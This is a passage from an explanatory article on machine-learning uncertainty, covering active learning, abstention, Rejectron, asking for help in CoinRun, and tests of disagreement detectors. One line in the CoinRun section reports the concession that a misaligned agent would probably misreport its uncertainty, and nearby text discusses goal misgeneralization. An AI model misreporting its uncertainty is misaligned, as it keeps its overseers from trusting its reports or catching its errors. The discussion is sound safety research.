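| Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 |

On Waterbirds, most of the gain from active learning came from birds on the wrong background, where accuracy rose by an average of 25 points. The network selected those pictures for labeling far more often than chance would predict, although it was given no information that backgrounds mattered. Active learning helped more when such pictures were scarcer in the pool.

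Networks without pretraining did no better with active learning than with randomly chosen examples, and sometimes did worse. On Waterbirds, they selected more pictures with water in them, whichever bird was shown. Tamkin and colleagues think pretraining makes the relevant features easier to separate. As evidence, they fitted a linear classifier to the networks' features to identify both bird and background. It was right 40% of the time with the pretrained network and 31% without pretraining, compared with 25% for guessing. They call the pretrained features "far more linearly separable", which overstates a difference of nine percentage points.

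The two-weight classifier suggests how a single network can find deciding pictures even when it has learned the wrong rule. Trained from zero, it scores ordinary pictures at 1 or −1 and the husky in the desert at 0.6. Its answer for the husky follows rule B, but the animal pulls the score toward zero, so the husky is closest to the boundary and uncertainty sampling picks it. This doesn't work if the network barely responds to the animal. If the background changed the features ten times as much as the animal does, the husky would score 0.98, and normal variation among ordinary pictures would hide the difference.

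The Waterbirds task was probably not fully ambiguous. If the 40 starting labels were a random sample, they would have included about two mismatched birds on average, with a 13% chance of including none. So the experiment mostly shows that networks can find more of a rare kind of picture they have already seen. It is weaker evidence about a training set like ours, which has no pictures that decide between the hypotheses.

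On tissue samples and satellite images, which look very unlike the pretraining images, active learning with a pretrained model did no better than labeling randomly chosen images, and sometimes did worse. *Plex* (2022) found that large pretrained image models make good active learners with margin sampling. But in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), two standard methods did not improve when a pretrained network only selected the images and a different network was trained on them from scratch. The benefit may depend on using the same features to select images and to learn from them.

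Tamkin and colleagues add that a learner can only ask about pictures in the pool, and that the labels must be fairly free of noise. Noise is a particular risk when a single label decides between two rules. If annotators make mistakes 10% of the time, the user will discard the correct rule 10% of the time. Taking the majority label from three annotators lowers that to 2.8%, provided their mistakes are independent.

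### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results don't favour disagreement as clearly as the theory does. On tabular data, no method in the *probly* experiments beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most didn't beat the ordinary model with inputs chosen at random. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty alone. The paper suggests this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful anyway. Poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty could also be responsible.

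One set of results in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) puts several of the rules side by side:

| Rule | Accuracy at half the budget | Accuracy at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| Margin sampling | 59.4% | 63.4% |
| BALD | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Core-set | 59.8% | 64.0% |
| BADGE | 60.5% | 64.6% |

With half the budget, BADGE was as accurate as random choice with three-quarters of it. BALD was the weakest of the active rules.

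The ranking of selection rules changes with the task. *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026) compared rules for choosing which pages to label when training a network to read sheet music. In one training setup, choosing diverse pages was barely better than choosing at random. In another, it started out worse than random but quickly caught up with the best uncertainty rule. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, warns that active learning may fail to beat random labelling when there are few initial labels, when batches are large, or when the distribution shifts. It calls omitting the random baseline a critical flaw and recommends repeating that baseline, because the reported accuracy of random labelling can differ by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings.

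Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of how well an acquisition rule finds deciding pictures. If the labels name the animal, a classifier that follows rule B already classifies 99% of the pictures in our pool correctly. The label that replaces rule B with rule A raises accuracy on the pool by one point, less than most of the differences in the table, but raises accuracy at the new site by 25 points. A test set for comparing how well acquisition rules find deciding pictures should contain many more contested pictures than the pool, as the Waterbirds test did.

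### Preference labels

Developers of language models collect many labels in which a person compares two answers and picks the better one. Houlsby and colleagues showed in 2011 that BALD can choose such comparisons too. They suppose that each item u has a hidden value f(u), and that the person prefers u to v with probability

Φ((f(u) − f(v)) / (√2 σ))

where σ is the amount of noise in the person's judgement of each item and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A comparison is then a yes-or-no label on a pair, and the same scores apply.

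Suppose that in every pair so far, the better answer was both more accurate and longer. People might value accuracy, or they might value length. These two hypotheses disagree about a pair with a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. If they give the short answer probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 of being preferred, the pair's BALD score is about 0.86 bits. For a pair of nearly identical answers, both hypotheses give each answer a probability of 0.5. The BALD score is then zero, but the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, so selecting pairs by entropy could mean paying people to choose between near-duplicates.

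BALD did significantly better than random choice on three preference datasets that Houlsby and colleagues made by turning numerical data into comparisons. They used Gaussian processes on small tables, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about language models. But the choice of pairs matters at any scale, because a million more comparisons in which the accurate answer is also the longer one would fit both hypotheses equally well.

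## Deciding whether to answer, abstain or ask

Better labels improve the next version of a classifier, but new photographs arrive before that version is ready. For each one, the user can let the classifier answer, have it abstain (decline or hand the decision to a person), or ask somebody for the missing information. The right choice depends on the cause of the uncertainty.

| Situation | Response | Main risk |
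|---|---|---|
| Novel input, but the hypotheses agree | Answer, and check a sample | The set of hypotheses is too narrow |
| The hypotheses disagree | Ask for a deciding label | The label is wrong or comes too late |
| The request omits something the sender knows | Ask the sender | The question was unnecessary |
| The outcome is random even for a complete request | Abstain, or report the odds | The randomness comes from a feature nobody recorded |

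Suppose a wrong answer costs €10, an abstention €1 and a label €5. Answering then has a lower expected cost than abstaining whenever the chance of error is below 10%.

Rules A and B agree on the infrared lion, so the chance of error calculated from them is zero. The user still has to add the chance that a missing hypothesis, such as the rule about tawny animals, is correct. If they put that at 5%, answering costs €0.50 on average and is the better choice. The 5% can't be computed from A and B, but a person can check some of the answers. If the answers for 30 randomly chosen infrared pictures are all correct, the error rate on such pictures is below 9.5% with 95% confidence.

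If A and B are equally likely, the classifier has a 50% chance of error on the husky in the desert and should not answer. Abstaining costs €1 and a label costs €5, so for this picture alone it should abstain. But if 250 of the next 1,000 pictures will show huskies in deserts, abstaining on all of them costs €250, and one correct label would avoid that. A blurred picture has the same 50% chance of error, but labelling it does not help classify the next blurred picture, so the classifier should abstain every time.

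### Answering only when the hypotheses are unanimous

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyse the strictest form of abstention, in which a classifier answers only when all the hypotheses in H that fit every training label agree. If the correct rule is in H and the labels contain no mistakes, the classifier never gives a wrong answer, because the correct rule is one of the hypotheses that agreed. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs.

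Coverage is the share of inputs from the training distribution that get an answer. For a finite H, a short argument shows that it is high. The region where the surviving hypotheses disagree contains no training examples, since all the survivors label those correctly. H has 2^|H| subsets, so there are at most that many possible regions. The chance that m random examples all miss a particular region of probability ε is at most e^(−εm). Adding up these chances and setting the total to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

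coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With ten hypotheses, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the classifier answers at least 99% of inputs and makes no errors on them. If it answered every input, its error could be as high as 0.6% under El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound.

The coverage guarantee applies only to the training distribution. At the new site from the section on shift, where a quarter of the pictures show huskies in deserts, rules A and B agree on only 75% of the pictures. The argument for zero error still works for any input, even one with very low density. It is the strongest argument for answering on the infrared lion, but it requires H to contain the correct rule, which the user can't check. If H contains only A and B but the tawny rule is correct, the two rules agree on the wrong answer.

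El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a zero-error strategy can't, in general, guarantee any coverage when the set of hypotheses is infinite. For example, suppose the points lie on a circle, the hypotheses are straight boundaries, and every training point has the label 0. Some line can still separate any new point from the training points, so hypotheses that fit the training data disagree about every new point's label.

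The two-weight classifier has the same problem. Its training lions all have features (1, 2), and a new lion might have (1.1, 1.9). The weights (−1.8, 1) give the training lions a score of 0.2 and the new one −0.08, so a boundary that fits all the labels classifies the new lion as a husky. Real lions vary more than this, which rules out many such boundaries. For linear classifiers, coverage approaches 100% as labels accumulate if the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians. Testing for unanimity also takes little computation in the linear case. The test adds the new picture to the training set with the label 1, then with the label 0, and the classifier abstains if each version can be fit by a straight boundary.

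### Guarantees for arbitrary new inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a small error rate and in return get guarantees for many infinite sets of hypotheses. The new inputs can come from any distribution Q, however different from the training distribution P. The learner needs a batch of them without labels. Otherwise, an adversary could find one picture that the classifier gets wrong and send it a thousand times. Their method, Rejectron, takes n labelled inputs and n new ones:

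1. Train a classifier h on the labelled inputs.
2. Search H for the hypothesis c with the highest score. The score is the share of the batch on which c and h differ, counting only inputs not yet rejected, minus n + 1 times the share of training inputs on which they differ.
3. If the score is above ε, reject every input on which c and h differ, and search again. Otherwise, stop and answer the rest.

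One disagreement on the training inputs outweighs disagreement on the whole batch, as in the Detectron test for harmful shift, so c has to fit the old labels as well as h does. If h is rule B, the search on 1,000 pictures from the new site finds rule A, with a score of 0.25. Rejectron then rejects the 250 huskies in deserts and answers the other 750 pictures correctly. The strange boundary that misclassifies one lion no longer matters because it differs from h on too little of the batch.

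Disagreement is what limits the errors. Suppose h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch among the inputs it still answers. The correct rule, if it is in H, fits every training label and differs from h on all those mistakes, so it would score above ε and the search would not have stopped. For future inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on Q ≤ 2ε* and rejections on P ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

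Here, d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. It is 2 for the two-weight classifier. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 pictures of each kind, the bound on the error is 79%, which is useless. With a million of each, it is 3%.

Density comes in when we ask how many new inputs the method will reject:

rejections on Q ≤ rejections on P + TV(P, Q)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under P and under Q. At the new site it is 0.25, so Rejectron may reject up to a quarter of the pictures plus the share it rejects on P. After a switch to infrared it is 1, so the bound permits rejecting everything. But if H contains only A and B, Rejectron rejects no infrared lions in deserts, because both rules give them the same label. Low overlap between P and Q therefore permits abstention but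 doesn't require it.

A second bound covers inputs that are at most Λ times as common as they were in the training distribution P. The share of new inputs that are of this kind and get rejected is at most Λ times the rejection rate on P. If huskies in deserts had been 1% of P and were now 25% of inputs, Λ would be 25. With a rejection rate of 0.1% on P, at most 2.5% of new inputs would then be of this kind and rejected.

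Goldwasser and colleagues also describe URejectron, a version that ignores the labels and looks for any two hypotheses that agree on the old inputs and differ on the new ones. "Always answer 0" and "answer 1 if the picture is infrared" are such a pair, so if H contains both, URejectron would reject every infrared photograph. It therefore behaves more like a novelty detector, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject inputs unnecessarily.

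All these guarantees require the labelling rule to stay the same, so they offer no protection against concept shift. They also weaken when H is slightly wrong. If the best hypothesis errs on a share η of both old and new inputs, no method can guarantee errors plus rejections below the order of √η, which is about 10% for η = 1%, up to a constant. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstaining can be unfair. Commercial classifiers that infer gender from a face have been very inaccurate for dark-skinned people, and a system that abstained mostly on those faces could also do harm. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

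*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reaches similar guarantees with a weaker learning procedure, which has to handle label noise on only one side. The paper illustrates the idea with four points that match our photographs. The old inputs are u and −u (say, a lion in a desert and a husky in snow), and the new batch adds v and −v (a husky in a desert and a lion in snow). The hypotheses are straight boundaries through the origin. The labels of the old pair don't determine those of the new pair, so the classifier should abstain on v and −v. But every boundary puts v and −v on opposite sides, so none can separate the new pair from the old.

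Slice-and-Dice therefore splits the pictures by the classifier's answer before comparing old with new. If the classifier follows rule B, one half contains all the desert pictures. The old ones show lions and the new ones show huskies, so a boundary based on the animal separates them and the method rejects the huskies. Because all the old pictures in that half have the same answer, telling old from new is the same task as finding a hypothesis that keeps the old answers and changes some of the new ones. Density comparison and disagreement pick out the same inputs here because the comparison uses only hypotheses from H. An unrestricted classifier trained to tell old from new would also reject infrared lions.

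A user may prefer to accept or refuse a batch as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced a model for this in 2023, called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner tests the unlabelled batch, then either returns a classifier with a guaranteed error rate on the new distribution or refuses. It has to accept, with high probability, when P and Q are the same. If the user wants an error of at most 10% at the new site, the learner would have to refuse the whole batch, because either A or B could be wrong on a quarter of the pictures. Rejectron would still answer 750 of them. The benefit of the model is that it allows fast algorithms for some standard sets of hypotheses when the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. Early algorithms could refuse a batch over a tiny shift, but some later ones tolerate moderate shifts.

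### Asking for help in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the platform game from the introduction, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" both fit the training levels. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment in which Czempin and colleagues (2026) moved the coin and let the agent ask for help. At every time step, the agent either followed its trained policy or asked, and once it asked, a mentor played the rest of the level. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask by the average reward at each frequency of asking.

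The baseline asked at random at the start of a level. Neither an ensemble nor SVDD beat it, whether SVDD used the game's images or the agent's internal features. SVDD learns a compact region around the training observations and flags anything outside it. Two simple rules did best. One asked when the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold. The other asked with a fixed probability at every time step, regardless of what was happening in the game.

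The time-based rule works because levels that go wrong last longer. With a 1% chance of asking per step, an agent that gets the coin after 100 steps has a 63% chance of having asked, while one still stuck at the wall after 300 steps has a 95% chance. Plaut points out that this helps only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, most of these requests would come too late. Plaut also calls the success of all the methods moderate at best. The researchers hypothesize that the elaborate detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those OOD detection researchers usually study.

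An earlier version of the experiment, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), supports a more specific explanation. Agents using confidence thresholds asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after they had missed the coin, and rarely when they met it. The researchers then trained two controllers on the levels with moved coins to decide when to ask. Such training is unrealistic in practice, but it shows what information was available. The controller that saw the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

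Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. If so, no hypothesis built on those features could be "get the coin", and neither comparing such hypotheses nor scoring density on the same features would reveal the ambiguity. Better features would not fully solve the problem, because both goals require running right and jumping over the same obstacles until the agent reaches the coin. Even an ensemble containing both goals would mostly agree on the next action. The goals differ in where the agent should end up, so a detector that looks one step ahead may not find the disagreement until the agent is about to reach the coin.

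In the earlier experiment, confidence thresholds did worse than asking at random at every step, although the later result might suggest the opposite. But the mentor's role differed between the two experiments. In 2024, the mentor supplied one action and then returned control to the agent, which could head straight back to the wall. In the later experiment, the mentor played the rest of the level, so a late request could still lead to the coin.

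If the designers can still train the agent, a more direct remedy is to add examples that distinguish the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced this test, reports that agents pursued the wrong goal less often when a larger share of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training on levels that distinguish the goals, without assuming that anyone knows in advance which levels those are. It assumes that the reward is reliable on those levels. It notes that if every level available before deployment fits both goals, other approaches may be necessary, such as asking for help.

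### While nobody answers

A person may take minutes to reply, but an agent may have to act within seconds. Plaut suggests doing nothing in the meantime or following a safe fallback policy, and reports a simple test with language models that use software tools. Twelve models attempted 144 simulated tasks, and another model graded their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models when they should quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. No prompt mentioned safety without also offering the option to quit, so some of the improvement may have come from mentioning safety.

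Plaut and colleagues also prove that asking can work even when some mistakes are irreparable. Their agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is too far from those it has seen. Over time, both its average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of asking fall to zero. The proof assumes that knowledge transfers between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. This is a novelty trigger, so it has the same problem with representations. If a moved coin barely changes the measured distance, the agent will treat the level as familiar and won't ask. Plaut says that a suitable measure of similarity should place situations far apart when they call for different actions, but finding one for CoinRun would require knowing that the coin matters.

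Another objection is that a badly trained agent could have reasons not to ask. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. The paper presents asking as part of training an agent to be unsure of its objective, not as a way to detect an agent that is already misaligned.

### Unclear requests

The question "Who won the race?" has no single answer until we know which race. The doubt is not about any rule the model learned, and a model with perfect knowledge would still have to ask. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give this kind of doubt a term of its own. Let z be a complete version of the request, θ one of the models in an ensemble, and q(z,θ) that model's prediction for that version. Averaging over the possible versions gives q(θ), and averaging over the models as well gives q. Then

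H(q) = E[H(q(z,θ))] + E[KL(q(z,θ) ‖ q(θ))] + E[KL(q(θ) ‖ q)]

The terms on the right are, in order, residual aleatoric, specification and epistemic uncertainty. The last is the usual mutual information. The standard split combines the first two as aleatoric uncertainty, so it can't show whether asking the sender a question would help.

Suppose someone asks for the label of a photograph but forgets to attach it. The photograph is equally likely to show a lion in a desert or a husky in snow. The table applies rules A and B to this request and to two familiar pictures.

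| Request | Residual aleatoric | Specification | Epistemic | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | Abstain |
| Missing picture | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | Ask the sender |
| Husky in desert | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Improve the model |

All three have a total entropy of 1 bit, so that measure would not distinguish them. Vashurin and colleagues' advice for the epistemic term is to "improve the model", which for the husky means getting a label that decides between the hypotheses.

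One test of the specification term used 1,000 questions about short passages, with the sentences containing the key information deleted from a copy of each passage. A language model proposed five ways to fill in what might be missing. With an ensemble of small language models, specification uncertainty separated the incomplete passages from the intact ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.54 for the residual term. Plain entropy, which uses no proposed clarifications, also did fairly well, at 0.73 to 0.78 across three ensembles. The specification term had a clearer advantage on a set of trivia questions, many of which had several interpretations, where it reached 0.60 to 0.67 and plain entropy was no better than guessing.

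Guessing the missing information was a poor substitute for asking. The ensembles answered 87% to 92% of questions correctly with intact passages and 31% to 36% with damaged ones. Averaging over the five proposed clarifications raised accuracy on the damaged passages only to 46% or 47%. The split also didn't help find wrong answers to complete questions, where plain entropy did better than the residual term in all six comparisons.

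The specification term depends on the model that proposes the clarifications. If the proposals are too alike, the estimate will be too low, and implausible proposals can make it too high. More data on requests and answers can't correct these errors, because the same spread of answers could come from missing details or from real randomness. Vashurin and colleagues also didn't test the epistemic term on a case like rules A and B. They tested it on detecting unfamiliar images, where it did about as well as the residual term unless the mask covered the whole object.

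An unclear request can hide an undetermined concept. Suppose the sender of the missing photograph says only that the animal is out of place, so the photograph could show a husky in a desert or a lion in snow. Rule A answers 0 for the husky and 1 for the lion, and rule B does the reverse. Each rule gives an average of 0.5, so the epistemic term is zero and the specification term is 1 bit. Under the formula, the user should ask the sender, who replies that it was a husky. The total is still 1 bit, but all of it is now epistemic because the rules disagree about the husky. Vashurin and colleagues mention another estimate that averages over the models first. Under that estimate, the original bit would be residual aleatoric and the user should abstain, which is no better. A user should recompute the terms after each clarification.

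The system should also treat the two kinds of reply differently. The sender's reply completes one request and should apply only to that request. A label for the husky should go into the training set, where it affects how the system classifies every later husky in a desert. If a system stored "I meant yesterday's race" as a training example, it might learn that "the race" always means that particular race.

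## Testing whether a detector measures what it claims

The right response to a warning depends on what caused it, so a user needs to know whether a disagreement score really measures disagreement. The usual evidence is a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is weak evidence because OOD inputs are usually novel and the hypotheses usually disagree on them too.

Suppose the familiar pictures are ordinary photographs of lions in deserts and huskies in snow, and the foreign ones are infrared photographs of huskies in deserts and lions in snow. A density detector gives the foreign pictures high scores because they are infrared. A disagreement detector also gives them high scores, but it does so because rules A and B conflict on them. Both detectors do very well, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish them. Real benchmarks have the same problem. For a detector trained on CIFAR-10,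 house numbers look unlike the animals and vehicles in the training set, and the training labels also don't determine how to classify them.

### Four sets of photographs

A better test changes the camera and the combination of animal and background separately. This gives four sets of pictures, each either ordinary or infrared, and either matched (lions in deserts, huskies in snow) or swapped (huskies in deserts, lions in snow). Half the pictures in each set show lions and half show deserts, so a detector can't tell the sets apart just by responding to huskies or to sand. Here are made-up scores for four pictures from each set.

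| Set | Density detector | Disagreement detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, matched | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 |
| Ordinary, swapped | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.81, 0.84, 0.85, 0.88 |
| Infrared, matched | 9, 12, 13, 16 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.07 |
| Infrared, swapped | 10, 11, 14, 15 | 0.82, 0.83, 0.86, 0.87 |

The next table gives the AUROC for each comparison. For example, the density detector scores ordinary swapped pictures higher than ordinary matched ones in 8 of 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

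| Comparison | Density detector | Disagreement detector |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared against ordinary, matched pictures | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Infrared against ordinary, swapped pictures | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Swapped against matched, ordinary camera | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Swapped against matched, infrared camera | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both changed at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bottom row of the table is the usual benchmark. Real detectors will give less tidy numbers. Where the table has 0.5, an AUROC of 0.2 is as bad as 0.8, because in both cases the detector is responding to the wrong factor. Small differences from 0.5 may be chance. If a score ignores the factor, its AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 with 50 pictures per set and about 0.03 with 200.

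The user has to state how inputs are represented before building the test sets. If the detector counts pairs of animal and background, swapped pictures are novel as well as ambiguous, and a high AUROC on them is correct. Ambiguity and novelty can't be separated for rules A and B in that representation.

Which sets count as "matched" also depends on the hypotheses considered. The rule about tawny animals contradicts A and B on the infrared lion but agrees with them on the infrared husky in snow. A disagreement detector that flags only the lions may have found such a rule, while one that also flags the huskies is more likely to be responding to the camera.

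### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, looked for pairs of scores in which one responds only to epistemic uncertainty and the other only to aleatoric. They tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using ImageNet and then CIFAR-10. They tested for epistemic uncertainty by checking whether scores could pick out digitally corrupted photographs, and for aleatoric uncertainty by checking whether scores were higher on photographs that human annotators disagreed on how to label.

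Splitting uncertainty with the entropy formula gave highly correlated estimates of its two parts for all twelve methods that allow it. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was at least 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable because photographs that people find ambiguous are rarer in ImageNet, so networks also learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable part at 0.45 or less.

The best method changed with the task. The Mahalanobis score was best at detecting corrupted photographs and almost unrelated to the annotators' disagreement. Its lead in detection is less impressive because it was the only method trained on those corruptions at that strength, and the lead disappeared when the corruptions were slightly stronger. Still, the rank correlation between this score and an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15, far lower than any split achieved. Other methods were best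 at predicting which answers were wrong, and still others at giving accurate probabilities. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted their ranking on ImageNet.

The corrupted photographs don't isolate novelty, though. The corruption lowered the network's accuracy by 27%, so the photographs were harder to interpret as well as unfamiliar.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to treating correlation between aleatoric and epistemic scores as failure. If the same photographs are both ambiguous and poorly understood, two accurate scores have to be correlated. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the same point. De Jong and colleagues instead run two experiments in which they vary the amount of training data from 1% to 100%, which should affect only the epistemic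 score, and randomise between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should affect only the aleatoric one.

For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic score passed, since its correlation with the accuracy lost to label noise was only 0.015. The aleatoric score failed because its correlation with the accuracy lost to smaller datasets was 0.947. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised the epistemic score's correlation with label noise from 0.31 to 0.985. This may be partly because the pretrained networks all started from the same weights.

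This is a kind of crossed test, but it uses averages over a whole dataset, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good result doesn't guarantee good scores on individual pictures. The test also assumes that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, so a perfect disagreement detector would fail it on huskies in deserts.

A December 2025 study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argues that no single measure suits every task. It derives a measure of epistemic uncertainty from each of three ways of penalising mistakes. The first is mutual information, the second is based on variance, and the third comes from counting wrong answers. The third measure is zero whenever all the hypotheses choose the same answer, however much their confidence differs. For example, if two hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 to the same answer, the mutual information is 0.21 bits but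 the third measure is zero.

With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information detected CIFAR-100 pictures with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.762 for the third measure. When the researchers used the measures to choose which inputs to label, the third measure did best. For deciding when to abstain, the study proves that the right quantity is total uncertainty, computed with the penalty the user cares about. Someone looking for concept ambiguity wants to know whether hypotheses give different answers. The third measure comes close to capturing this, but an OOD benchmark would have led them to reject it.

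All these epistemic measures miss an error that every hypothesis in the collection shares. Wizgall and colleagues therefore define epistemic uncertainty as the deployed predictor's expected avoidable loss, averaged over every truth that remains plausible. Suppose rules A and B are equally plausible, but all ten networks in an ensemble follow rule B. For the husky in the desert, the ensemble predicts 1 with a variance of 0. The truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected squared error is 0.5. Half of that error is the spread between the two rules, and the other half is the squared gap between the ensemble's prediction and the rules' average of 0.5. Most of the methods in their tests tracked the spread more closely than the full quantity.

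### Rulers removed by hand

Novelty is easier to isolate if the same picture exists with and without the novel element. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, made such pairs from skin photographs with rulers in them and breast ultrasound images with annotations. They trained networks on images without these additions. Then they copied each of the 478 images that had one and, in the copy, covered the addition with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. If the network's diagnosis differs between the original and the copy, the addition is the likely cause.

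They tested 16 detectors on recognising images with something added and on recognising wrong diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC of three of the detectors with one type of network.

| Score | Rulers | Wrong skin diagnoses | Annotations | Wrong ultrasound diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mutual information (dropout) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
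| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis score responded to the additions but was little better than guessing at finding wrong ultrasound diagnoses. Mutual information was better at finding wrong diagnoses but responded poorly to the additions, and not at all to rulers. Some rulers made the network more confident.

Comparing the pairs also showed that some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler or annotation was there, which the AUROCs don't reveal. When the researchers discarded the least confident predictions, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the remaining images with additions, but a test of error detection still counts them as successes. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance and then by confidence left the most trustworthy predictions but also discarded the most images.

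The AUROCs for rulers compare images of different patients, who may differ in other ways. A stricter test would compare each image with a copy edited to remove the ruler. The editing might leave traces, which a user could check by patching ruler-free images the same way and seeing whether their scores rise. For the lions and huskies, two cameras side by side could photograph the same animal at the same moment.

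The study covers only one side of the crossed test, because a wrong diagnosis isn't necessarily a contested one.

### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of uncertainty scores for language models use questions with one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested the scores on questions with several right answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often each answer appears in Wikipedia along with the question's key words. For a question that asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa gets 67% and Anna 33%. They measured a model's error as the KL divergence between this distribution and the model's own.

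A model that gives Elsa 67% has an entropy of 0.91 bits and no error, while one that gives Elsa 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits and an error of 1.29 bits. Using entropy to rank the two models by error therefore puts them in the wrong order.

The experiments showed the same problem. Each score was evaluated by its chance of ranking two questions correctly by error, so guessing would give 0.5. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, mutual information from an ensemble of three language models got 0.85 to 0.87. On the two sets of questions with several answers, it got 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.58 to 0.60. For one model, semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, got 0.91 on TriviaQA but 0.55 and 0.66 on the other two sets. On the most ambiguous questions, some scores were lower when the error was higher.

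Tomov and colleagues also prove that no function of a model's answer probabilities can fix this, because the same probabilities could be exactly right or badly wrong. Their argument about mutual information is less damaging. If each member of an ensemble puts all its probability on a different answer, and those answers are in fact equally likely, mutual information is at its maximum even though the averaged prediction is perfect. But the members disagree, so a disagreement detector should fire. The example shows only that mutual information doesn't measure the error of the average.

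It is also debatable whether a model should copy Wikipedia's frequencies, since a model that always names Elsa always gives a correct answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because the scores did well on TriviaQA anyway.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) made a closer match by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and a third leaves out a detail the model needs. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models by measuring how well rejecting the answers each score rated most uncertain improved the rest. On their scale, 1 is ideal and 0 is equivalent to random rejection.

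| Score | Single answer | Several answers | Single answer and missing detail, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Every score got worse in both cases, but for opposite reasons. When a question has N equally good answers, a model that can produce all of them gives each a probability of 1/N, so its apparent uncertainty rises to log N even though all the answers are correct. When a detail was missing, the models almost always picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for questions they got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, and the newest model they used was GPT-4.1, so current models may behave differently. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and treats detecting ambiguous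 requests as a separate task.

Concept ambiguity arises when two rules fit the same examples, which differs from the ambiguity of a question that has several answers or lacks a detail. To test for it, one could give a model a few labelled customer reviews in which every complaint is long and every compliment short, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or length, then ask it to label a short complaint. A disagreement score should be high, and it should fall if the examples also include a labelled short complaint. Writing the reviews in an unusual dialect would add novelty.

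### Signs of a mislabelled detector

A user who can't build all four sets can still look for four warning signs in a disagreement score.

| Sign | Check | What a sound score should do |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks label noise | Randomise 20% of the training labels and retrain | Stay high on the husky in the desert and rise only slightly on ordinary pictures |
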